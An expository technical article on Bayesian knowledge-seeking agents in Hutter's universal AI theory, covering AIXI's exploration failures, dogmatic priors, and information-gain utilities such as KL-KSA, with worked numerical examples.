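# Bayesian knowledge-seeking agents and the design of experiments

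## Agents, environments and Bayesian learning

A Bayesian knowledge-seeking agent is a mathematical model of a learner that chooses its actions to find out what kind of world it is in. It is part of a general theory of learning and acting in unknown worlds that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has developed since about 2000. A simple example shows how such an agent differs from a learner that only observes. Two people want to know what is inside a locked box. One leaves it on a shelf and watches it for years, while the other shakes it for a few seconds. The watcher collects far more observations, but the box is always silent, which is consistent with any contents. Shaking it can show fairly well whether it holds a marble or a scarf.

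Siegel, Magid and colleagues (2021), in *Children's exploratory play tracks the discriminability of hypotheses*, showed children two tubes with different numbers of marbles, hid the contents of one tube in a box, and let each child shake the box for as long as they liked. Children shook the box longer when the two numbers were harder to tell apart by ear. Across 16 pairs of numbers, shaking time correlated at 0.95 with a standard measure of this difficulty. The number of marbles in the box made no difference. The children seem to have compared what they heard with what they would have heard if the other tube had been emptied into the box. To do the same in general, a learner needs a set of rival hypotheses, a prediction from each hypothesis for each possible action, and a rule for shifting belief between the hypotheses.

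### The interaction loop

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines an agent as a system that interacts with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept. A percept is an observation, such as a camera image or the sound of a rattle, and in some models also a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps every history to the next action. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data packets, whose percepts contain its sensor readings, and whose history is everything it has sent and received.

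An environment ν is a hypothesis about the world that specifies the probability of each possible percept, given any history and the action just taken. Multiplying these probabilities over cycles 1 to t gives ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ), the probability of the percepts e₁…eₜ given the actions a₁…aₜ. The true environment is denoted μ.

The bar in that expression means that an environment assigns probabilities to percepts given the agent's actions. It is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, because it assigns no probability to the actions themselves. An action may influence later percepts but does not affect the probability of earlier ones.

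The probabilities may depend on the entire history, so the environment can have hidden parts, or a lock that jams permanently after the third shake. Much of the research on reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) assumes instead that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next one, and often that the agent can always return to an earlier state. Hutter's model makes neither assumption, but it does treat the agent and the environment as separate, affecting each other only through actions and percepts. Leike considers this accurate for a program playing chess but often false for a machine whose circuits are part of the world it studies.

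### The mixture and Bayes' rule

The agent does not know μ. It starts with a list of candidate environments, possibly infinite, and gives each a positive weight w_ν, the prior probability that ν is the true one. To predict, it averages the candidates by weight. The result is the Bayesian mixture ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w_ν · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ), summed over all ν on the list.

When a percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that percept, then divides by the probability that the mixture gave to it. A hypothesis therefore gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. If it gave the percept zero probability, its weight becomes zero and stays there. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, show that the mixture ξ satisfies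 the definition of an environment, so an agent can plan with it exactly as it would with a single hypothesis.

Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about the box, each with weight 0.5. If the box holds a marble, a shake produces a rattle with probability 0.8. If it holds a scarf, a loose hinge still rattles with probability 0.2. The mixture's probability of a rattle is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The agent shakes the box and hears a rattle. The weight of the marble hypothesis rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the weight of the scarf hypothesis falls to 0.2. For the next shake, the mixture's probability of a rattle is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

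| Action and percept | Probability if marble | Probability if scarf | Marble's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shake, rattle | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shake, silence | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Watch, silence | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row shows the watcher's situation. Both hypotheses predict silence from a box that nobody touches, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by one, and they stay the same even after ten years of watching.

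### The universal prior

Bayes' rule leaves open where the first weights come from. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal induction in the 1960s, proposed taking in every hypothesis that a computer could calculate and favoring the simple ones. In Hutter's extension to agents, the weight of an environment is

w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on a fixed universal computer. Each further bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit program starts out about a million times more probable than one that needs 30 bits. The weights add up to no more than one, because the theory admits only programs of which none is the beginning of another. Nothing computable gets weight zero, so the agent can in principle come to believe in any computable world, however odd, if the evidence keeps pointing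 there.

Switching from one universal computer to another changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be very large. In the long run, a passive predictor recovers from even a terrible choice of computer. However, Leike concludes that no guarantee about a finite stretch of time can be independent of that choice.

No program can compute the universal mixture. Leike and Hutter prove this for passive prediction by contradiction. If some program could compute it, a second program could use it at every step to find the probabilities of two possible next symbols, and print the less probable one. The mixture would give each printed symbol a probability of at most one half, and so the first t symbols together at most 2^(−t), which shrinks towards zero. But because a program generates the sequence, it is on the list of hypotheses with some fixed positive weight, and the mixture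 can never give it a probability below that weight, which is a contradiction. A program can produce successive approximations that converge to the right value, but without ever indicating how close they are. The universal mixture therefore serves as a standard for comparison, and practical work replaces it with smaller classes of hypotheses.

### Entropy and divergence in bits

To say how much an agent knows, and how far its predictions are off, the theory borrows two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a probability distribution p is

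Ent(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The same formula applies to the agent's weights. When they are 0.5 and 0.5, the agent in the example needs one bit of information to know what is in the box. The knowledge-seeking agents that Hutter and his colleagues later defined choose actions by how much they expect this entropy to fall.

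The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions, the true p and the predicted q:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x)).

The divergence is zero when the predicted probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten and the forecaster believes it is fair, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits per toss. If the coin is fair and the forecaster expects 90 percent heads, the divergence is 0.74 bits per toss, so unwarranted confidence produces a larger divergence here than unwarranted doubt. The divergence is infinite if the forecaster gives probability zero to something that can happen.

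### Solomonoff's error bound

The main reason for confidence in Bayesian mixtures is a result that goes back to Solomonoff. If the true environment μ is on the list with prior weight w_μ, then the expected sum of the mixture's prediction errors over an unlimited future is at most log₂(1/w_μ), whatever policy the agent follows. The error at each step is the KL divergence between the true probabilities of the next percept and those of the mixture.

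The proof is short. The mixture ξ is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w_μ times the true environment μ. So for every possible run of percepts, ξ is at least w_μ · μ, and the logarithm of the ratio μ/ξ is at most log₂(1/w_μ). The probability of a run is a product of one-step probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum of one-step terms. Its expected value is exactly the sum of the one-step divergences, which is therefore also at most log₂(1/w_μ). The policy doesn't affect the bound, because its choices contribute the same factors to μ and ξ, and these cancel in the ratio. Veness and colleagues prove a variant for agents that holds for every sequence of actions. It measures errors as squared differences between probabilities, and its ceiling is the natural logarithm of 1/w_μ.

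Under the universal prior, log₂(1/w_μ) is K(μ). If the shortest program for a world has 1,000 bits, the agent's total prediction error is at most 1,000 bits, however long it lives. Leike derives a bound on the number of mistakes for a deterministic sequence, when the predictor always bets on the symbol with the highest probability under the mixture. If a bet is wrong, the symbol that did come had a probability of at most one half. The mixture's probability for the true sequence therefore falls by at least half with each mistake, and it can never fall below w_μ. So the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes in a 1,000-bit world.

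Even for a learner that only predicts, the bound requires the truth to be on the list. If the truth is missing, Veness and colleagues show that the total error is still at most the logarithm for any hypothesis on the list plus that hypothesis's accumulated divergence from the truth. If a hypothesis is close to the truth, its divergence adds little to this limit for a long time. The bound also limits the total error but not when the errors occur, so a few mistakes may come very late. Leike notes that the universal mixture's confidence in the right continuation of a computable sequence can approach certainty more slowly than any computable function.

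### Actions the agent never takes

Solomonoff's bound counts errors only on percepts the agent receives. Suppose the box holds a marble. An agent that shakes it at every step makes an error of 0.28 bits on the first shake, when the true probability is 0.8 and the mixture predicts 0.5. The errors shrink as the marble hypothesis gains weight, and their expected sum approaches 1 bit, or log₂(1/0.5), as the number of shakes grows. An agent that only watches correctly predicts silence every time, so it makes no error. By this measure the watcher is the better predictor, even though after ten years it would still give even odds on what a shake would sound like.

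That answer is a counterfactual prediction, a prediction of what would follow an action that the agent does not take. On-policy prediction concerns the percepts that the agent's own policy brings about. Leike shows that, with probability one, the mixture's on-policy beliefs about the entire remaining stream of percepts converge to the truth. So does the agent's estimate of its policy's value, which is the discounted reward it can expect from continuing to follow that policy. No similar guarantee holds for other policies. Another policy may be worth much more than the agent believes, and an agent that avoids it because of that belief never receives the evidence that would correct it.

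The weights converge in the long run, but not necessarily to the truth. If two environments assign the same probabilities to everything that can happen under the agent's policy, the ratio of their weights never changes, however much they differ under other policies.

In ordinary forecasting, every observation is evidence about every option. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of choosing between an umbrella and sunglasses. The choice does not affect the weather, so when it rains the forecaster learns the loss for both options, which is 0.3 with the umbrella and 1.0 with the sunglasses. Once actions influence percepts, an observation is direct evidence about the action taken, and is evidence about other actions only as far as the hypotheses connect them. Silence from an untouched box is no evidence about what shaking or weighing it would show, but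 a rattle is some evidence about what the box would weigh on a scale, because the marble hypothesis makes a prediction about both.

An agent that tried every action often enough would avoid this difficulty, since all its predictions would then be on-policy. But trying everything is slow, some actions cannot be undone, and most experiments tell a learner little that it does not already know. In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) define an agent whose only goal is to gather information about its world, and prove that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. Their proof concerns what the agent eventually knows, but a learner with limited time also needs to know which actions would lead it to good theories sooner, and how much sooner.

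## How a reward-seeking agent experiments, and why it can stop too soon

Hutter introduced AIXI, the best-known agent in his theory, in 2000. Its goal is to maximize the reward it expects under the universal mixture, not to learn. Although it has no instruction to explore, it often gives up immediate reward to run an experiment, because what it learns can increase its later reward. It stops experimenting when it no longer expects the later gain to exceed the immediate loss, and this can happen while a much better policy is still undiscovered.

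### How AIXI chooses an action

If an agent knew the true environment μ, finding the best policy would only be a matter of computation. AIXI does the same computation with the universal mixture ξ in place of μ. For an agent with a lifetime of m cycles, Hutter defines the action in cycle k as

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

Here rₖ is the reward in the percept eₖ, max(a) takes the largest value over all possible actions, and Σ(e) sums over all possible percepts. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The agent multiplies the total reward in each possible future by that future's probability under the mixture. For the last cycle, it finds the best action after every history that could lead there. One cycle earlier, it averages over the possible percepts, given what it would do after each, and again finds the best action.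 It repeats this step back to the present. Computer scientists call this alternation of averages and maxima expectimax.

Each later maximum stands to the right of a sum, so the agent chooses its later actions after seeing the earlier percepts. This makes information valuable to it. Suppose the agent with the locked box may shake it once, and then earns a reward of 1 if it names the contents correctly. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, a guess without shaking earns 0.5 on average. After a shake, the agent can answer "marble" to a rattle and "scarf" to silence, and either answer is right with probability 0.8. The shake earns nothing itself but raises the expected reward by 0.3, so the agent will shake the box if the penalty for shaking is less than 0.3. The shake would not raise the expected reward if the agent had to fix its answer beforehand.

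An experiment can also be informative without increasing AIXI's expected reward. If the marble hypothesis starts with a weight of 0.9, a rattle raises it to 0.97 and silence lowers it to 0.69. The best answer is "marble" in both cases, so the agent earns 0.9 on average with or without the shake. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI's exploration as implicit, meaning that AIXI values reducing uncertainty only where it helps to earn reward. The paper contrasts this with the bonuses that some learning algorithms give for novelty alone.

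### A known option and an unknown one

An agent can have a discount factor γ instead of a fixed lifetime, so that a reward n steps ahead counts only γⁿ times as much as one now. Its effective horizon is how many steps ahead it must look to cover all but a small share of the total discounted value.

Suppose such an agent has two options at every step. The known one pays 0.6. The unknown one pays 1 forever with probability p, and otherwise 0 forever, and a single try reveals which. Let the values be scaled so that a reward of 0.6 at every step is worth 0.6. If the agent tries the unknown option and it pays, the agent stays with it and gets a value of 1. If it does not pay, the agent loses one step and returns to the known option, which is then worth 0.6γ. A try is therefore worthwhile if

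p + (1 − p) · 0.6γ > 0.6, or p > 0.6(1 − γ) / (1 − 0.6γ).

| Discount factor | Steps that hold 90 percent of the value | The agent tries the unknown option if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 0.015 |

With a discount factor of 0.9 and p = 0.2, trying the unknown option is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.54 = 0.632. The agent tries it even though its expected reward on the first step is only 0.2, because the other 0.432 comes from being able to go back. An agent that had to stay with its choice would need p to be above 0.6.

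At p = 0.1, trying the unknown option is worth only 0.586, so the agent takes the known option. It receives 0.6, as both hypotheses predicted, so its weight on the hypothesis that the unknown option gives 1 stays at 0.1. The calculation is the same at every later step, so the agent never tries the unknown option. It predicts its own rewards perfectly, but if the unknown option does give 1, it receives 0.4 less per step than it could, forever.

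More patience would solve this problem because the test takes only a single step. Some discount functions make the effective horizon grow as the agent gets older, so the threshold for p falls towards zero and the agent eventually makes the test. In a general environment, however, an experiment may take as long as the agent's whole horizon.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

In 2003, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", and claimed that it would learn to act optimally in every relevant environment. He had no proof, and he recognized that on-policy convergence, where predictions become accurate for the actions the agent takes, is not enough. To choose optimally, the agent also needs accurate predictions for the actions it doesn't take. He also showed that acting can be much harder than predicting. A predictor makes at most 20 mistakes on a sequence with a 20-bit program,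 but an agent facing a lock that gives a reward only for the right 20-bit code may need about a million attempts, whatever its policy.

A guarantee for agents therefore has to be more modest. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions. At each step, both compare the value V* of the best policy with the value V of the agent's policy, starting from the situation the agent has reached. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V* − V goes to zero in every environment on the list. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over the first n steps goes to zero as n grows. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as they become rare.

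Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau refuted Hutter's conjecture in 2010. He proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments meets even the weak version, because such an agent eventually stops exploring.

Leike's proof starts from a simple world in which a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and an exploratory action sends the agent on a detour with no reward. Later detours are longer, and one that starts at step t lasts long enough that the rewards after it make up at most 1/t of the discounted value.

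Suppose AIXI kept exploring in this world forever. Each time it began exploring, at step t, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t. AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, so its estimate at these steps would shrink to zero. But AIXI gives this world a positive prior weight w_μ, and because the world is deterministic and assigns probability 1 to every percept, its weight never falls below w_μ. AIXI can therefore always expect at least 0.5 · w_μ from the safe action. Since AIXI maximizes expected reward, it cannot keep exploring once the estimated value of doing so falls below this bound, so it must eventually stop exploring for good.

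A second world is identical up to that step, but afterwards the exploratory action leads to a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI receives the same percepts in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both and never discovers the change. From then on it earns 0.5 per step where it could earn 1, so even the average gap does not shrink to zero. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. A longer horizon does not help, because the detour grows with it.

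Leike points out that Bayesian agents do explore, but not completely. Part of this failure also extends beyond AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In one world of their proof, the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop taking long runs of "down", because each run loses a fixed share of the value. But in another world, such a run unlocks a reward of 1 per step, which the policy never finds.

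Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that is weakly optimal in deterministic environments when rewards are discounted by a constant factor. The agent adds occasional long bursts of exploration to a planner similar to AIXI. No computable policy can achieve weak optimality in this setting, and for some discount functions no deterministic policy can. Still, the construction shows that AIXI fails to be weakly optimal because it explores only when the expected reward justifies it, and not just because its environment is unknown.

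### Dogmatic priors

Orseau's theorem holds for every prior over all computable environments, but it does not establish how late the last exploration comes. With a badly chosen prior, exploration may never begin. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any computable policy, such as always choosing the known option. They construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture until the agent first deviates from this policy, then gives zero reward forever. They mix this punishing environment with the ordinary mixture and give the punishing environment most of the weight. They call the result a dogmatic prior, and it is still universal because every computable environment has positive weight.

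Suppose the agent gives the punishing environment 99 percent of the weight. Deviating from the policy is worth 0 if that environment is the true one and at most 1 otherwise, so the agent values deviating at no more than 0.01. Following the policy is worth the same under both hypotheses, so the agent keeps following it as long as the policy's expected value stays above 0.01.

Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. With a dogmatic prior for a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI keeps following that policy and gets a third of the maximum reward, although tossing a coin would get half on average. In the same way, an agent choosing between slot machines can get stuck on any machine whose expected payout is not zero.

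More data does not help as long as the agent follows the policy. As with the watcher and the silent box, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so the odds stay at 99 to 1 even after a million steps. Only a deviation from the policy could separate the hypotheses, but unlike the watcher, the agent has a reason not to experiment, because its prior makes every deviation look disastrous.

A passive learner would soon recover from a prior this bad. Dividing the weight of every ordinary hypothesis by 100 raises Solomonoff's error bound by log₂ 100, or less than 7 bits, which allows at most seven more mistakes on a deterministic sequence. The learner sees the next symbol whatever it predicts, but AIXI can act so that it never makes the decisive observation. The same change to its prior can therefore make it lose most of the available reward for as long as it runs. Leike and Hutter conclude that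 AIXI can have no general guarantee like the one for prediction, which holds up to a constant whichever universal computer defines the prior.

One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward. The threat of permanent punishment doesn't affect its choices, and AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences in this case. Another is a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses all describe worlds with finitely many states, in which it can always return to a state it has left. None of these hypotheses involves permanent punishment, so the agent becomes strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon also grows without limit.

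Leike and Hutter designed their prior to be dogmatic, and they regard the universal computer behind it as unnatural, so their result does not show that a typical universal prior is dogmatic. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural universal computer that would exclude ones like theirs. One could require that the computer need only a short program to imitate some standard one, but then the definition depends on which computer is chosen as the standard.

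### Optimal on average

AIXI's defenders can reply that these results are based on the wrong standard. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Orseau, state that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments and weighted by the universal prior, than AIXI. AIXI may do badly in a particular environment because doing better there would reduce its weighted reward in others by more than it gained.

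Suppose that 100 agents with a discount factor of 0.9 face the example with two options, each in its own world, and that the unknown option gives reward in 10 of these worlds. If all of them stay with the known option, their values add up to 60. If all of them try the unknown one, the 10 lucky agents get 1 each and the other 90 get 0.54 each, which adds up to 58.6. Staying is the better policy, although 10 agents miss out on 0.4 per step forever. An agent can't find out whether it is one of the 10 without risking a step without reward.

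According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. In this example, the agent can be certain enough to stop while there is still a 10 percent chance that it is missing the better option. It only needs to expect that the next experiment would lose more reward than it gains.

BayesExp, a later agent, achieves weak asymptotic optimality by adding phases of exploration. Leike and Hutter note that this requires it to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent that declines such experiments may be acting sensibly.

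But how much an average means depends on its weights. If unknown options really pay in 10 percent of cases, an agent that starts with p = 0.1 is right not to try them. The universal prior's weights come from the lengths of programs on a chosen computer, and there is no evidence that the worlds an agent might face occur with those frequencies. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with one universal prior can score almost as badly as possible when its score is averaged using the weights of another. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, is almost optimal under some universal prior.

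Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy and any rival, some computable environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival at the point where they differ.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of universal computer may matter in practice, but note that researchers often consider it irrelevant in the limit because it changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits. This argument works for a predictor, but dogmatic priors show that it fails for an agent that chooses its own evidence. The defence of AIXI is therefore sound for anyone who accepts AIXI's prior, but it gives no independent reason to accept that prior.

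### Removing the reward

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed removing the reward rather than keeping it and forcing the agent to explore more. He argued that an agent that depends on rewards is not fully autonomous, because they have to come from some "teacher" who defines the task. His earlier theorem had also shown that rewards can lead AIXI to settle for suboptimal behavior. His alternative agent is halfway between Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. It chooses actions, as AIXI does, but its only goal is to explore its world completely.

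An agent that values only information gives no weight to the known option's steady reward of 0.6. When p is 0.1, trying the unknown option once yields 0.47 bits of information on average, while taking the known option again yields no information about the unknown one. The agent therefore tries the unknown option immediately, as it would for any p between 0 and 1.

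## Choosing actions for the information they yield

AIXI ranks possible futures by their rewards. An agent without rewards must rank them by some other quantity that it can calculate from its own history. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) compare three such quantities in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They note that an agent using any of them differs from a reward-seeking Bayesian agent only in its utility function. The list of hypotheses, Bayes' rule and the alternation of averages and maxima stay the same. The hard part is defining how much a percept teaches the agent, and Orseau's original definition works only in worlds without chance.

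### Surprise in a world without chance

Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agents value percepts that are improbable under their mixture ξ. After a history h, the Square agent has utility −ξ(h) and the Shannon agent has utility −log₂ ξ(h), where ξ(h) is the mixture's prior probability of the percepts in h, given the agent's actions. If every hypothesis is deterministic, an agent that seeks improbable percepts is also seeking knowledge.

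A deterministic hypothesis gives each percept a probability of 1 or 0, so a single wrong prediction refutes it. The mixture's probability of a history then equals the total prior weight of the hypotheses that the history has not refuted. An agent that prefers improbable histories therefore prefers histories that refute as much of its prior as possible.

Suppose a box holds between one and eight marbles, and the agent gives each possible count a weight of 1/8. It can set a scale so that a lamp lights if the count is above a number it chooses. If it chooses four, either result refutes hypotheses with half of the total weight. If it chooses seven, a lit lamp would reveal the exact count, but the chance of that is only 1/8, and a dark lamp would refute just one hypothesis. The average surviving weight is 0.5 with the scale at four and 0.78 with the scale at seven, so the Square agent chooses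 four. The Shannon agent also chooses four, because its utility is the number of times the surviving weight has halved, which averages 1 bit at four and 0.54 bits at seven.

The two agents are named after their expected utilities over one step. The Square agent's is −Σ ξ(e)², the negative of a sum of squares, and the Shannon agent's is the Shannon entropy of the next percept. The agents can prefer different actions. Suppose one action has three equally probable percepts, and another has a 60 percent chance of a common percept and a 2.5 percent chance of each of 16 rare ones. The Shannon agent chooses the second action because its entropy is higher, at 2.57 bits against 1.58. The Square agent chooses the first because its sum of squares is lower, at 0.33 against 0.37. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, notes that the Shannon utility has no upper limit as a percept's probability approaches zero.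 The Square utility can never exceed zero, so the Shannon agent is much more strongly drawn to rare events.

### Why noise attracts these agents

A percept can also be improbable because the world itself is random. Aslanides and colleagues separate the two causes in the mixture's formula, Σ w_ν · ν(e). Weights w_ν between 0 and 1 express the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, while probabilities ν(e) between 0 and 1 express noise, which would remain even if the agent knew the truth. The Square and Shannon utilities depend only on the combined probability ξ, so they reward noise as much as learning.

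Suppose an agent has two hypotheses, A and B, each with a weight of 0.5, and can take three actions:

- "Wait" always returns the same percept.
- "Noise" returns one of eight symbols at random, with equal probabilities under both hypotheses.
- "Test" returns 1 with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. Otherwise it returns 0.

Under the mixture, each of the eight symbols from Noise has a probability of 1/8, so Noise has an expected Square utility of −8 × (1/8)², or −0.125, and an entropy of 3 bits. The two results of Test have a probability of 0.5 each, which gives an expected Square utility of −0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. Wait has a Square utility of −1 and an entropy of 0 bits. Both agents therefore choose Noise, but the weights remain at 0.5 because each symbol has the same probability under both hypotheses.

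The agents will make the same choice at every later step, because the next random symbol always has 3 bits of entropy, however many they have already seen. Even a noise source with three equally probable symbols would score higher than the test on both measures. Aslanides describes how to trap such an agent deliberately, by giving the noise source so many symbols that their improbability outweighs anything the agent could gain by exploring elsewhere. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever. Simulations with a noisy tile in a maze reproduce this behavior.

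Removing the Noise action would not fully solve the problem, because Test is noisy too. As the agent becomes certain that A is true, the entropy of the test's result falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, but no further. If another experiment could settle an unrelated question about which the agent had 0.4 bits of uncertainty, the Shannon agent would still prefer to repeat Test, even though it already knew that A was true.

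### Expected information gain

Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2013 agent, KL-KSA, by basing its utility on its weights instead of its percepts. The information gain from a percept e is the fall in the entropy of the weights:

IG(e) = Ent(w) − Ent(w | e),

where w stands for the weights before the percept and w | e for the weights after it. To choose an action, the agent averages this gain over the possible percepts, using the mixture's probabilities. Test changes the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, in one direction or the other, so the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. Its expected information gain is therefore 0.531 bits. Noise and Wait leave the weights unchanged and have no information gain.

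| Action | Square: −Σ ξ(e)² | Shannon: entropy of the percept | KL-KSA: expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Noise | −0.125 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Test | −0.5 | 1 bit | 0.531 bits |

KL-KSA chooses Test. The "KL" in its name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appears when one rewrites the expected gain. Aslanides gives the derivation line by line. It starts from the definition,

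Σₑ ξ(e) · [Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)].

By Bayes' rule, ξ(e) · w(ν | e) = w(ν) · ν(e). Writing out both entropies and substituting this product turns the expression into

Σ_ν w(ν) · Σₑ ν(e) · log₂ (w(ν | e) / w(ν)).

Bayes' rule also makes the ratio w(ν | e) / w(ν) equal to ν(e) / ξ(e), so the inner sum is a KL divergence, and the expected gain is

Σ_ν w(ν) · KL(ν, ξ).

In this form, an action is informative if the hypotheses' predictions differ from their weighted average. For Test, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits under A and the same under B. For Noise, both hypotheses' predictions equal the weighted average, so both divergences are zero.

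Splitting the logarithm into two parts gives another form, the mutual information between the hypothesis and the percept:

Ent(ξ) − Σ_ν w(ν) · Ent(ν).

The Shannon agent maximizes Ent(ξ), the entropy of the percept under the mixture. KL-KSA maximizes this entropy minus the entropy that would remain, on average, if it knew which hypothesis was true. The difference, which is the mutual information between the percept and the hypothesis, is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits for Test and 3 − 3 = 0 bits for Noise. Mutual information is symmetric, so how much a percept reveals about the hypothesis equals how much knowing the hypothesis would improve the prediction of the percept. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) lists this among the equivalent ways to understand the quantity.

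The subtraction also explains when the Shannon agent is good enough. If all hypotheses are deterministic, they have no entropy of their own, and Leike notes that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking values then coincide. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes maximum entropy sampling, in which maximizing information gain reduces to choosing the experiment whose outcome has the highest entropy. This works whenever the amount to subtract is the same for every available experiment, as with an instrument that has the same measurement error wherever one points it, but the Shannon agent goes wrong when some actions are noisier than others.

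### Results that leave the agent less certain

The expected information gain can never be negative, because a KL divergence can't be. It is zero only if all hypotheses with positive weight make the same prediction. However, *Optimal experimental design* points out that this holds only on average over outcomes, so a single result can increase the agent's uncertainty.

Suppose the first test returned 1, which raised the weight of A to 0.9, and the agent is considering a second test. With probability 0.82 the second test also returns 1, the weight of A rises to 0.988, and the entropy falls from 0.469 to 0.095 bits. With probability 0.18 it returns 0, the weights go back to 0.5, and the entropy rises to 1 bit. The expected gain is 0.82 × 0.374 − 0.18 × 0.531, or 0.211 bits. This is less than half the expected gain of the first test but still positive, so KL-KSA repeats the test even though the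 result could leave it less certain than before.

*Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) measures the gain from a result differently, as the KL divergence of the old weights from the new ones. This is how far the agent's beliefs have moved, so it is never negative. By this measure, the contradictory second result is worth 0.737 bits and the confirming one only 0.096 bits. The average is again 0.211 bits, so agents using either measure choose the same actions, even though a contradiction is a loss under the earlier measure and a large gain under this one.

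The two measures differ when one adds up past results. After a 1 and then a 0, the agent's entropy has fallen by 0.531 bits and risen by the same amount, for a total of zero. The movements of its beliefs add up to 1.268 bits, even though its final weights equal the original ones. Sun and colleagues demonstrate this with 1,000 random draws from a distribution over three values. The sum of the one-step gains rose steadily, while the divergence of the current beliefs from the original ones went up and down. They conclude that an agent can treat these gains like ordinary rewards only when it is planning ahead.

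The agent's entropy can also fall when its beliefs move away from the truth. If A is true, the first test still returns 0 one time in ten. The weight of A then drops to 0.1, and entropy falls by 0.531 bits, as it would after a correct result. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives the expected information gain from a scoring rule that penalizes such errors by scoring a forecaster on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. A correct result improves the agent's score by 0.848 bits and a misleading one worsens it by 2.32 bits, so the average improvement is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.32, or 0.531 bits. The agent can't calculate its actual score, because it doesn't know the truth, but it can calculate the expected improvement, which is only as reliable as its hypotheses and weights.

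### Planning over several steps

The agent's total gain is the sum of the falls in its entropy at each step. Each step starts with the entropy left by the one before, so the intermediate values cancel, and the total is the starting entropy minus the final entropy. The expected total is the sum of the expected one-step gains. Two tests have an expected gain of 0.531 + 0.211 = 0.742 bits. A third adds 0.120 bits on average, with an expected gain of 0.531 bits if the first two disagreed and 0.030 bits if they agreed. However many tests the agent runs, its expected gain cannot exceed the 1 bit of uncertainty it started with.

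Repeating a test becomes less valuable, so the agent has a reason to vary its experiments. An equally good test on an unrelated question would be worth 0.531 bits, compared with 0.211 for repeating the old one. In the interview with MIRI, Orseau expected the 2013 agent to behave this way, leaving a source of information for a while to explore elsewhere and perhaps returning to it later.

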